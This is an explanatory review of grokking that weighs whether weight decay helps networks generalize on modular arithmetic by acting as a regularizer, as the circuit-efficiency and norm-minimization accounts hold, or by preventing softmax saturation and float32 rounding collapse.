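# Weight decay in grokking: regularizer or numerical stabilizer?

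## What grokking is and why the role of weight decay is disputed

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data early but at first does no better than guessing on data held back from training. Then, after a long stretch with little apparent change, it starts to answer the held-back data correctly too. Researchers at OpenAI first described the pattern in 2022, using small puzzles built from arithmetic tables. On many such puzzles, grokking does not occur unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) by a small fixed proportion at every step.

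Researchers disagree about why weight decay matters so much in grokking. Some think it acts as a regularizer, pushing the network towards solutions with smaller weights, which are the ones that generalize. Others think it mainly stops the network's outputs from growing so large that learning becomes very slow or rounding errors halt it.

### Addition modulo 113

The most common test case is addition modulo 113. The input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) train on 40% of them in their main experiments, about 5,100 pairs, and test on the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that it is a number. It can therefore get every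 training pair right by memorizing the answers, but this doesn't help it answer the test pairs. Random guessing gives an accuracy of just under 1%.

In a typical run with weight decay, training accuracy gets close to 100% early while test accuracy stays near chance, then rises sharply much later. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 30% of the pairs. All five of their runs had memorized the training set by about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but test accuracy approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs. They analyzed the trained network's internals and found that it places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. So at least two different solutions fit the training pairs perfectly, and the network found the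 memorized table before the rotation algorithm.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described a more extreme case in *Grokking*, the first report of the effect. They trained a transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level and improved very little before step 100,000.

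### Why the loss keeps falling after every answer is right

The network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Training computes the gradient of this loss, meaning how much the loss would change with each weight, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

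The loss on one example depends only on the logit margin m, which Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) define in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* as the correct answer's logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the others (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, a smooth stand-in for the largest of them). The loss is exactly log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and its gradient on the correct logit has size e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so neither is zero at any finite margin.

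A toy case with three possible answers, the first of them correct, shows what follows from this:

| Logits | Probability of correct answer | Loss | Size of gradient on correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 8, 0, 0 | 0.9993 | 0.00067 | 0.00067 |
| 16, 0, 0 | 0.9999998 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000002 |

Each row doubles the logits of the row above, which lowers the loss without changing the prediction. Once a network gets every training answer right, it can always lower the loss by scaling up its logits, and Nanda and colleagues call this the easiest improvement available at that point. They also correct a common summary of grokking, that the network generalizes after reaching zero loss. The network reaches perfect accuracy, but cross-entropy loss never reaches zero.

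A network can scale up its logits just by making its weights larger. The weight norm measures the overall size of the weights and is the square root of the sum of their squares. In a simple layered network without bias terms (constants added at each layer), multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the logits by c raised to the number of layers. With three layers, making the weights 10% larger makes the logits 33% larger. This growth doesn't help the network fill in the missing table entries.

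The last column of the table shows how the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. At large margins, each extra unit of margin divides the gradient by about 2.7, so going from a margin of 5 to a margin of 15 weakens it roughly 22,000-fold. This is saturation, and it would happen even on a computer with unlimited precision. It weakens the whole training signal from an example, including any part that might have steered the network towards the rotation algorithm. Adam, the optimizer in many grokking experiments, offsets some of this weakening by dividing each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size.

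Floating-point arithmetic adds a further difficulty because it keeps only a limited number of digits. The common float32 format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. It can represent numbers as small as 10⁻³⁸, but near 1 its steps are about 10⁻⁷ wide, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 returns exactly 1. Standard softmax code computes a similar sum, 1 + e⁻ᵐ. When the margin m is large enough, this sum rounds to 1, and the correct answer's loss and gradient become exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this error softmax collapse.

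### Two procedures under one name

"Weight decay" can mean two things, and the difference matters for the theories. The first is an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weight norm to the loss. Training then follows the gradient of the total. The second is decay proper, which leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step.

For plain gradient descent the two are the same. The gradient of the penalty (λ′/2)‖θ‖², where θ stands for all the weights together, is λ′θ. A step with learning rate α therefore subtracts αλ′θ, which is decay by the proportion αλ′. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the equivalence breaks down for Adam. There the penalty's gradient passes through the same division as the rest, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink by less than they should, and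 no choice of λ′ reproduces uniform decay. Their remedy, AdamW, applies the decay separately:

θ ← θ − η · (Adam's rescaled gradient + λθ)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that even momentum, the common practice of averaging recent gradients, breaks the equivalence.

The fraction of each weight that weight decay removes per step is the learning rate times λ, so λ alone does not show how strong the decay is. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.001, which removes only 0.1% of each weight per step. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient would halve about every 700 steps. Values of λ also do not carry over between optimizers. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) found that the best λ for a transformer under AdamW was 5,000 times the best λ for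 a simpler network under ordinary gradient descent with momentum. They attribute the gap to Adam's rescaling of gradients, but part of the gap comes from the different learning rates, since the fraction removed per step differed by a factor of only about 170.

Some of the theory of grokking assumes an L2 penalty, while many of the experiments use AdamW. For example, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, define the total loss as cross-entropy plus a multiple of the squared norm, which AdamW does not in general minimize. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges with a learning rate that never rises and does not decay too fast, it reaches a stationary point of the original loss, subject to the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in absolute value, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Roughly,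 this means that no small move within the constraint would lower the loss. At λ = 1, every weight ends up between −1 and 1, which is a different constraint from a small norm.

How much this matters late in training is less clear. Adam adds a tiny constant ε, often 10⁻⁸, to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. When saturation has pushed the gradients far below ε, the rescaling stops working. Barron and colleagues find that the balance between gradient and decay then resembles that of a very weak L2 penalty of strength ελ.

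### What the early experiments found

Power and colleagues compared training methods on another kind of table, for combining rearrangements of five objects, and gave each run 100,000 steps. Weight decay helped the most, more than halving the training data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Some generalization happened without it when a large share of the table was in the training set. Pulling the weights towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also worked, though less well. They concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not only, because near-zero weights suit the task.

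Nanda and colleagues got a starker result. When they trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 with λ = 0, their network did not grok, and they saw no sign of the rotation algorithm forming. Weaker decay meant a longer delay. Modulo 53, where the table is much smaller, the network grokked with λ = 5 but not with λ = 1. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, also produced grokking at moderate settings, while a penalty on the absolute values of the weights never did. When the training set held 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalized at once. Those runs all kept λ = 1, so they don't show that weight decay is unnecessary with large training sets. The evidence for that comes from the 2022 experiments.

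Recent work finds much the same dependence. Trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97, Manir and Rupa's simpler network memorized the training data but did not grok within 400,000 steps at λ = 0.00001. At λ = 0.001 it grokked in all three runs, after an average delay of about 25,000 steps, and at λ = 0.002 it could no longer fit the training data. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a very small network trained on 80% of the pairs for addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs with no weight decay, in 90% at a strength of 0.1 and in none at 1.0. Weight decay therefore seems to change the likelihood of grokking rather than simply turn it on or off, and too much prevents it.

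The best-known picture of grokking shows a million-step run on division modulo 97 that used Adam with no weight decay. Power and colleagues chose this setup to show how late generalization can begin.

### Three things weight decay might be doing

Weight decay could matter because it may influence which solution the network learns. The memorized table and the rotation algorithm both fit the training data. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights, so it would favour the algorithm if the algorithm can produce the same logits with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues call such a solution more efficient.

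Weight decay could instead matter because it limits the growth of the logits. Prieto and colleagues argue that after memorization, gradient updates mostly scale up the model's existing outputs, and that weight decay counters this by shrinking the weights along the same direction. On this view, training would find the generalizing solution without weight decay if runaway logit growth did not interfere.

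A third possibility is that weight decay keeps learning fast by keeping the weights small. An update of a given size changes a network with small weights more than one with large weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) calls the size of the update relative to the weights the effective learning rate, and argues that grokking needs this rate to be high enough for the network to rebuild its internal features.

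These are hard to tell apart because shrinking the weights does all of them at once. If every weight in the three-layer network shrinks by 10%, the norm falls by 10%, the logits fall by 27%, and an update of fixed size becomes 11% larger relative to the weights. A drop in the norm around the time of grokking therefore does little to distinguish them. As Lyle and colleagues note, smaller weights may have led the network to the general solution, or the network may have found that solution first, and only then could its weights shrink without reducing accuracy.

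The word "grokking" conflates two questions: why generalization comes so late, and why it sometimes never comes. An explanation of one need not explain the other. It is also hard to establish that a run would never generalize, because every experiment stops at some point. The million-step run would have counted as a failure if it had stopped at 100,000 steps, the limit used in the comparison of training methods. A run that saturation has only slowed might still generalize with more steps. But more steps may not help if the correct answers' gradients have rounded to exactly zero, or if training has settled on the memorized table because nothing favours the alternative.

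## The circuit-efficiency account: weight decay favours the cheaper solution

Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed argument that weight decay acts as a regularizer. They treat a network as containing two mechanisms, or circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, such as the rotation algorithm. The network's output is the sum of the two circuits' logits. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller weight norm.

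Training minimizes a total loss, the cross-entropy plus an L2 penalty of strength α:

L = cross-entropy + (α/2)‖θ‖²

After memorization, the cross-entropy gradient enlarges the weights while the weight-decay penalty shrinks them. These two forces balance separately for each circuit at a minimum of the total loss. An efficient circuit produces larger logits per unit of norm, so it ends up stronger. Even when the cross-entropy is close to zero, training can lower the total loss by shifting norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. Test accuracy rises when the generalizing circuit's logits for the correct answers exceed the memorizing circuit's logits for wrong ones.

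Grokking follows if the network can form both a circuit that generalizes and one that doesn't, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Without the last condition, the network would generalize from the start instead of after a delay.

### A worked example with two circuits

The numbers in this example are illustrative and assume an L2 penalty. Suppose there are 113 possible answers, and a circuit gives the correct one a logit higher by z than each of the other 112. The cross-entropy is then log(1 + 112e⁻ᶻ), which is very close to 112e⁻ᶻ once z is large. Suppose also that a gap of z costs a squared norm of a·z, with a = 40 for the memorizing circuit and a = 10 for the generalizing one. Squared norm grows in this way if the network strengthens a circuit by adding copies of it, because each copy adds the same logit and the same squared norm. (Varma said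 on the podcast AXRP (2024) that duplicating a circuit is more efficient than scaling it up, if the network has the capacity.)

With α = 0.0001, each circuit on its own minimizes 112e⁻ᶻ + (α/2)·a·z. Setting the derivative to zero gives 112e⁻ᶻ = αa/2, so z = log(224/(αa)).

| | Memorizing (a = 40) | Generalizing (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap z | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.0020 | 0.0005 |
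| Penalty | 0.0219 | 0.0062 |
| Total loss | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Weight norm | 20.9 | 11.1 |
| Logit margin | 6.2 | 7.6 |

The generalizing circuit has the lower penalty. It also has the lower cross-entropy, because increasing its logits adds less penalty, so training increases them further. Nanda and colleagues reasoned in the same way that training loss should settle slightly lower after generalization, and they report that it does. In a network with both circuits, moving one unit of gap from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one leaves the cross-entropy unchanged and reduces the penalty by 0.0015. Weight decay therefore favours this shift even when the network gets every training answer right.

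The last row shows a second effect of the same penalty. The margin, which is the gap minus log 112, equals log(2/(αa)), so the penalty stops the margins at 6.2 and 7.6, far below the level where float32 rounding erases the gradient. The single setting α therefore has both of the disputed effects, since it selects the more efficient circuit and limits the logits.

### The simulation

Varma and colleagues built a small simulation to check that their three conditions are enough to produce grokking. Its two circuits, one generalizing and one memorizing, are fixed lookup tables. Both give the right answers on the training pairs, but the memorizing table gives confident wrong answers on the test pairs. Gradient descent can only increase or decrease each table's contribution.

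Each table's strength is the product of two adjustable numbers, so that one circuit can start out learning more slowly than the other. The gradient on either number is proportional to the other number, so a circuit grows slowly while both are small. One number starts at 0 in both circuits. The other starts at 1 in the memorizing circuit but at 0.005 in the generalizing circuit, so the generalizing circuit's first gradient is 200 times smaller.

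At full strength, the generalizing table needs a norm of 1 and the memorizing table a norm of 2. The memorizing circuit grew first. The generalizing circuit started to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then replaced it, while the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues raised the norm the generalizing table needs to 4, its circuit never grew and test loss stayed high. When they kept that norm low but gave both circuits the same starting values, test loss fell together with training loss, so there was no grokking. The simulation shows only that the three conditions are sufficient for grokking, because Varma and colleagues built them in by hand.

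They also proved which mixture of circuits minimizes the total loss in a model of this kind, assuming that the circuits give identical logits on the training pairs. Suppose logits grow as the norm raised to a power κ. If κ is 2 or more, the minimum uses only the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, every circuit has some strength, proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), where P is its norm at full strength. The simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a circuit with half the P of another is eight times as strong.

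### Why there should be a critical dataset size

So far we have assumed that the generalizing circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derive this from the size of the training set. When one more example is added to the data of a network trained with weight decay, the network needs extra norm only if it gets that example wrong. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so its efficiency falls as the dataset grows, while a generalizing circuit already gets new examples right and never needs the extra norm.

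With only a handful of examples, the memorizing circuit should be more efficient than the generalizing one. There should then be a critical dataset size, D_crit, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The network should grok when the dataset is well above this size and keep memorizing when it is well below.

The strength of weight decay should not affect D_crit. In the worked example, the lowest total loss a circuit can reach is c(1 + log(112/c)), where c = αa/2. This loss rises with c for any c below 112, so the circuit with the smaller a has the lower loss at every value of α, and the crossover comes where the two values of a are equal. Stronger decay may bring the network to its final state sooner, but it should not change which circuit dominates. This prediction is risky because the strength of decay affects so much else about grokking.

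The theory does not predict a value for D_crit, as Varma confirmed on AXRP, because it has no formula for how efficient either circuit is. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* reports that the fraction of the table a very small transformer needs to grok depends more on the modulus than on the structure of the task. The efficiency account neither predicts this result nor rules it out.

### Measuring the cost of each circuit

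Varma and colleagues ran their main tests on addition modulo 113, using a one-layer transformer and AdamW. They trained some networks on random labels, which no rule can predict, to get networks that only memorize. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that only generalize, and checked that more than 95% of the size of these networks' logits came from the rotation algorithm. They could measure this because the algorithm's logit for inputs x and y and a candidate answer c is known to be a sum of terms cos(2πk(x + y − c)/113) for a few whole numbers k.

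They then varied the dataset size, the random seed and the weight decay. Memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce a logit of a given size when the dataset was larger, while generalizing networks needed the same norm at every dataset size. The generalizing networks usually had norms between 27 and 33. Memorizing networks reached that range at about 500 to 1,000 examples, or 4% to 8% of the table, and Varma and colleagues took this as their estimate of D_crit.

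The estimate is rough. The required parameter norm varied a lot between random seeds, perhaps because the norm the rotation algorithm needs depends on the value of k. Memorizing the real table may also take a smaller norm than memorizing random labels, because x + y equals y + x in the real table, so a network can store one answer for both orders. If this matters, the true crossover is at a larger dataset size.

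Both circuits also seem to be present during a single run. Nanda and colleagues removed the rotation algorithm's five frequencies from a network's logits at many points in training. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, this removal raised training loss by more and more, although the intact network's training and test losses barely moved. The network's training answers were coming increasingly from the algorithm, and the sum of its squared weights was falling. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, that sum and the test loss both dropped sharply. Nanda and colleagues interpret this last phase as weight decay removing the memorized answers. We would expect this sequence if the efficiency account is right, but the timing alone can't show that the shrinking weights caused the improvement.

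### Ungrokking

If D_crit exists, a network that has grokked should stop generalizing when training continues on a small enough subset of its data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table and then continued on a subset, including 70 runs with subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. On intermediate subsets, test accuracy settled between those extremes. They repeated the test at several strengths of weight decay, and the curves of final accuracy against subset size were almost the same.

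Results were similar on other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutation composition. Many of those networks ungrokked, and on most tasks the threshold did not depend on weight decay. In the modulo 113 runs, the strength of the generalizing circuit's logits relative to the memorizing circuit's changed steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude.

Some of the lost accuracy could be ordinary forgetting, because the starting networks had trained on the whole table, including every "test" pair. But forgetting alone would not explain why accuracy survives the removal of most of the table and then collapses over a narrow range of training-set sizes.

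In earlier experiments modulo 53, where 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs, Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked at λ = 5 but not at λ = 1. They suggested that such a small table can be memorized with small weights, so it takes stronger decay to favour the generalizing solution. This seems to conflict with the efficiency account, on which stronger decay cannot change which solution is favoured. The two can be reconciled if the runs at λ = 1 would have generalized with more training.

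Ungrokking is hard to explain by numerical stability alone. On that view, weight decay only removes an obstacle to reaching the generalizing solution. But in ungrokking, the network has already reached that solution and answers every remaining training pair correctly, with weight decay still applied. To explain why the network then loses the solution, a theory needs something that favours memorizing on small datasets but not on larger ones. Prieto and colleagues argue that small datasets prevent grokking without weight decay because they are easier to overfit, so rounding errors set in sooner, but this doesn't explain why a network that already generalizes would stop.

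A defender of the numerical account could reply that weight decay keeps shrinking the learned weights, and the gradient rebuilds only what is needed to fit the remaining pairs. But this reply relies on the efficiency argument, because the weights that survive are those that give the remaining pairs large logits for the least norm.

On AXRP, Varma argued that ungrokking also counts against two other explanations of grokking. One is that the network is slow to find a good internal representation of the numbers, and the other is that it moves randomly among solutions until it reaches one that generalizes. In ungrokking, the network already has both the representation and the solution at the start. Varma also recalled that ungrokking takes longer with weaker weight decay, as the theory implies, though the paper doesn't include that result.

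These experiments are good evidence that weight decay can select between solutions, but weaker evidence about why a network trained from scratch needs weight decay to grok, because they start with a network that has already learned the generalizing solution.

### Semi-grokking and the trouble with a single threshold

Near D_crit, the theory allows a network to settle on a mixture of the two circuits and get only some test answers right. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. The theory doesn't strictly predict it, because the theorem gives a mixture only when κ is below 2 and the theory doesn't fix κ for a real network. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with clear semi-grokking, and many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before generalizing fully.

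One network, trained on 1,532 pairs, reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues think it had learned a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit. They also expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training. The plateaus may therefore be temporary, which makes semi-grokking weaker support for the theory than ungrokking.

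The threshold also differs between the two kinds of experiment. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached a test accuracy of roughly 70%, while networks that started out generalizing kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. In every run compared, starting from a generalizing network also led to a lower final training loss than starting from random weights. So with too few pairs, a network trained from scratch may fail to find a solution with lower loss. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

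A failure to grok within a fixed number of steps therefore does not show that a dataset is below D_crit. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), all 16 networks trained on 25% of the data memorized it, and none grokked before training ended. For addition modulo 113, 25% is about 3,200 pairs, at least three times the estimated D_crit. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking at 10% or 20% of the table in 40,000 epochs, but the network with 1,532 pairs needed about 450 times as long to grok.

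Results from larger tables are harder to interpret. Nanda and colleagues' networks overfitted and never generalized when trained on 10% of the table modulo 401, even though that is about 16,000 pairs, more than the entire table modulo 113. With 20%, they generalized immediately. Either the generalizing circuit needs a much larger parameter norm at modulus 401, or training was too short for it to form. The theory doesn't determine which explanation is correct.

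### Gaps in the account

The circuits are loosely defined. Nobody has worked out how these networks memorize, so Varma and colleagues subtract the part of the logits that fits the rotation algorithm and treat the rest as memorization. They warn that this tends to overstate the generalizing circuit. Their theory also assumes that each circuit has its own weights, an assumption Varma called "completely unrealistic" on the AXRP podcast. In real networks, much of both circuits' norm comes from the same weights, so the total can't be divided cleanly between them.

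The theory also describes where training ends up more than how it gets there. It assumes, without explaining why, that the network learns the generalizing circuit slowly. Varma tentatively suggests that the circuit has several parts, each of little use until the others exist, whereas a network can memorize answers one at a time. The efficiency argument can explain why the network eventually generalizes, but how long that takes depends largely on this slow learning.

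Varma and colleagues do not say whether they computed the loss in float32 or float64. This could matter, because margins in such networks are larger than in the worked example. Nanda and colleagues used nearly the same set-up, and their final test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ implies an average margin of at least 15, just below the point where float32 rounding becomes a problem. Weaker decay would make margins larger still, so if Varma and colleagues used float32, rounding may have affected some of their runs, particularly those with weak decay. Rounding is unlikely to have caused the ungrokking, because when it wipes out the gradient that supports the correct answers, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights until the margins fall and the gradient returns.

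Most of the circuit-efficiency experiments showed no slingshots, the sudden spikes in loss that sometimes appear late in training. Nanda and colleagues could produce slingshots by lowering the precision of the loss calculation, and Liu, Cao and colleagues proved in *Grokking or Glitching?* that the spikes seen in long training without regularization come from rounding errors in the cross-entropy. The absence of spikes is therefore indirect evidence that rounding played little part, though it doesn't rule it out.

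According to Varma and colleagues, the biggest limitation of their explanation is that networks can grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues had already observed. If α is zero in the worked example, both circuits' losses approach zero as their logits grow, so the total loss no longer favours either one. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent has a mild bias of its own towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. Grokking would then be slower without decay but still possible.

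Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) test this weak point in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained transformers on addition and subtraction modulo 107, partly by knowledge distillation, which here meant imitating the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. When trained on 20% of the table without distillation, the networks failed to generalize within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. With distillation they generalized quickly in both cases, even though their weight norms rose. Singh and colleagues conclude that grokking is possible below the critical dataset size and requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

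The claim about dataset size is doubtful. They put the critical size at 25% of the table, partly because their own runs without distillation failed at that level and below. But 20% of the table modulo 107 is still about 2,300 pairs, more than twice the upper estimate of D_crit for modulo 113. Distillation also changes the loss, and therefore the trade-off between circuits that defines the threshold. Their result without weight decay is a more serious difficulty for the efficiency account. Information from the imitated network could make up for the missing preference between circuits, but the account can explain why the solution lasts once the penalty is gone only by appealing to an untested bias in gradient descent.

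## The norm-minimization account: a slow drift among solutions that fit the data

A more general version of the regularizer view does not depend on circuits. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Weight decay slowly moves the network through these settings towards smaller weights, and the network generalizes once its weights are small enough.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, gave an early form of this idea. For each weight norm, they found the lowest training loss a network could reach and recorded the test loss at the same point. Training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. Test loss was low only in a middle range, which they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with larger weights than this quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the data, and after that only weight decay moves it. Its norm then falls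 from w₀ as w₀e^(−λt), so it reaches the zone, at norm w_c, after a time

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/λ

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving λ doubles the delay, while doubling the starting norm adds only 0.69/λ to it.

They tested the formula on a small network that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When the network started with weights twice the usual size, the number of steps it took to fit the training data did not depend on λ, but the number it took to generalize was inversely proportional to λ. When it started with weights half the usual size, it generalized quickly at every λ they tried.

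The formula treats all the weights as shrinking freely, but the training loss must counteract some of the shrinkage or the network would stop fitting the data. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) raise a deeper objection in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. Many simple networks are homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the weights only scales the logits. Such a network can represent the same classifiers at every norm, so what it can express cannot explain why one range of norms would be better than another. A smaller norm can help only if the direction of the weights also changes as the norm shrinks.

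### First fit the data, then shrink the weights

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, worked out how the weights move. They study gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows when its steps are very small. With training loss F and an L2 penalty, the weights w obey

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

They proved that as λ approaches zero, the path splits into two stages. Over any fixed length of time, the λw term is too small to matter, so the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay. That path ends at a point where the loss gradient is zero. In an overparameterized network, which has more weights than it needs to fit the data, such points usually form a continuous curve or surface.

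The second stage begins at a time of order 1/λ. Weight decay still pulls the weights straight towards zero. Part of that pull points off the surface, but the loss gradient cancels this part by pushing the weights back as soon as they leave the surface slightly. Nothing opposes the part that points along the surface, so the weights slide along it in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

A model with two weights shows both stages. Suppose its output is w₁w₂x, and one training example requires w₁w₂ = 1. The penalized loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). Starting from (3.99, 0), the model gets very close to (4, 0.25), which fits the example, within about half a unit of time. The loss gradient never changes the difference w₁² − w₂², while weight decay shrinks it at the rate 2λ, so from then on

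w₁² − w₂² ≈ 15.94 · e^(−2λt)

With λ = 0.001, the weights move as follows:

| Time since fitting | w₁ | w₂ | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 4.01 |
| 500 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 1.72 |
| 2,000 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| 3,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.41 |

The product w₁w₂ stays within about 0.1% of 1 throughout the drift, which takes thousands of times longer than the fitting. Halving λ would double the drift time. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives the same behaviour in a larger model containing a product uv, where u² − v² decays to zero in a time of order 1/λ.

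The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that the solutions near the path form a smooth surface of local minima, and that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. The drift can stop at any point where no small move along the surface would reduce the norm to first order, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights reach the smallest possible norm.

Boursier and colleagues illustrate the theory with matrix completion, where the model must fill in the missing entries of a table. They used a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, which can be built from just three patterns of rows and columns, and hid about half of its entries. The model fitted the visible entries almost at once, but used many more patterns than it needed. During the slow stage, all but three of the patterns faded, and the model predicted the hidden entries correctly. A small weight norm favours low rank in this task,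 and the true matrix happens to have low rank.

### When the drift improves predictions

In the two-weight model, the drift reduces the norm by almost two thirds but doesn't change the predictions, because every point on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 gives the same output for every input. Boursier and colleagues likewise note that their theorem does not by itself imply any improvement in test loss.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an equally small model in which the drift does help. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example. Training starts from (−1, 1) and first reaches about (0, 2). These weights fit the example but would give 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves the weights to about (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly. The training loss was low within about 10 steps, but the test loss took a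 few hundred steps to fall.

According to *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026), late generalization can come only from weight changes that leave the outputs on the training data unchanged but alter outputs on other data. For models whose outputs are linear in their weights, trained with squared error, momentum β and an L2 penalty, Kim shows that these changes take a number of steps proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With decoupled decay, the number of steps is proportional to 1/(ηλ), so at a momentum of 0.9 the same λ takes ten times as many steps.

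This does not yet prove that a model groks, which also requires showing that the early solution generalizes poorly and the late one generalizes well. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty). In their simplest case, the right answer is always zero. Gradient descent quickly removes the errors on the training data, but the random starting weights still cause errors elsewhere until weight decay removes them. They also proved that a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. Their model has no hidden layers and learns no new features, so grokking does not require either.

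Musat's main experiment is closer to the arithmetic tasks. For a network with two layers of weights, he derived how the first layer should move if the second always fits the training data with the smallest possible weights. He then simulated this movement for addition modulo 37, recomputing the second layer at every step to keep the training loss at exactly zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000. Circular representations of the numbers also formed, as they do in ordinary grokking.

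The simulation imposes norm minimization, so it cannot show that ordinary training works this way. To test whether it does, Musat trained small networks on modular addition with squared error and weight decay, and compared each update with the direction that would reduce the norm fastest without raising the loss. The two directions were closest while the networks were grokking.

### Cross-entropy favours small norms too, but very slowly

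These theorems do not cover cross-entropy, the loss used in most grokking experiments. A network can hit its targets exactly under squared error but not under cross-entropy, so without weight decay, training with cross-entropy makes the weights grow forever. Boursier and colleagues describe the set of solutions for cross-entropy as lying "at infinity".

The normalized margin still gives a way to compare solutions of a homogeneous network. In such a network, multiplying the weights by c multiplies the logits by c^L, and the normalized margin is the smallest margin on any training example divided by the weight norm raised to the power L. In this theory, the margin is usually the correct logit minus the largest other logit, which is almost the same as the log-sum-exp version when margins are large. The normalized margin depends only on the direction of the weights. A direction with a larger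 normalized margin reaches any given margin with a smaller norm, so maximizing the normalized margin amounts to minimizing the norm at a fixed margin.

Gradient descent on cross-entropy is biased in this direction even at λ = 0. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for homogeneous networks, gradient descent converges in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the normalized margin. This gives some support to Varma and colleagues' untested suggestion that gradient descent alone mildly favours efficient circuits.

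The bias acts very slowly because of saturation. In the simplest case, the margin m grows at the rate e^(−m), so m is about log t. Doubling the margin from 16 to 32 raises t from about 9 million to about 80 trillion. For linear classifiers, the distance from the best direction shrinks roughly as log log t / log t.

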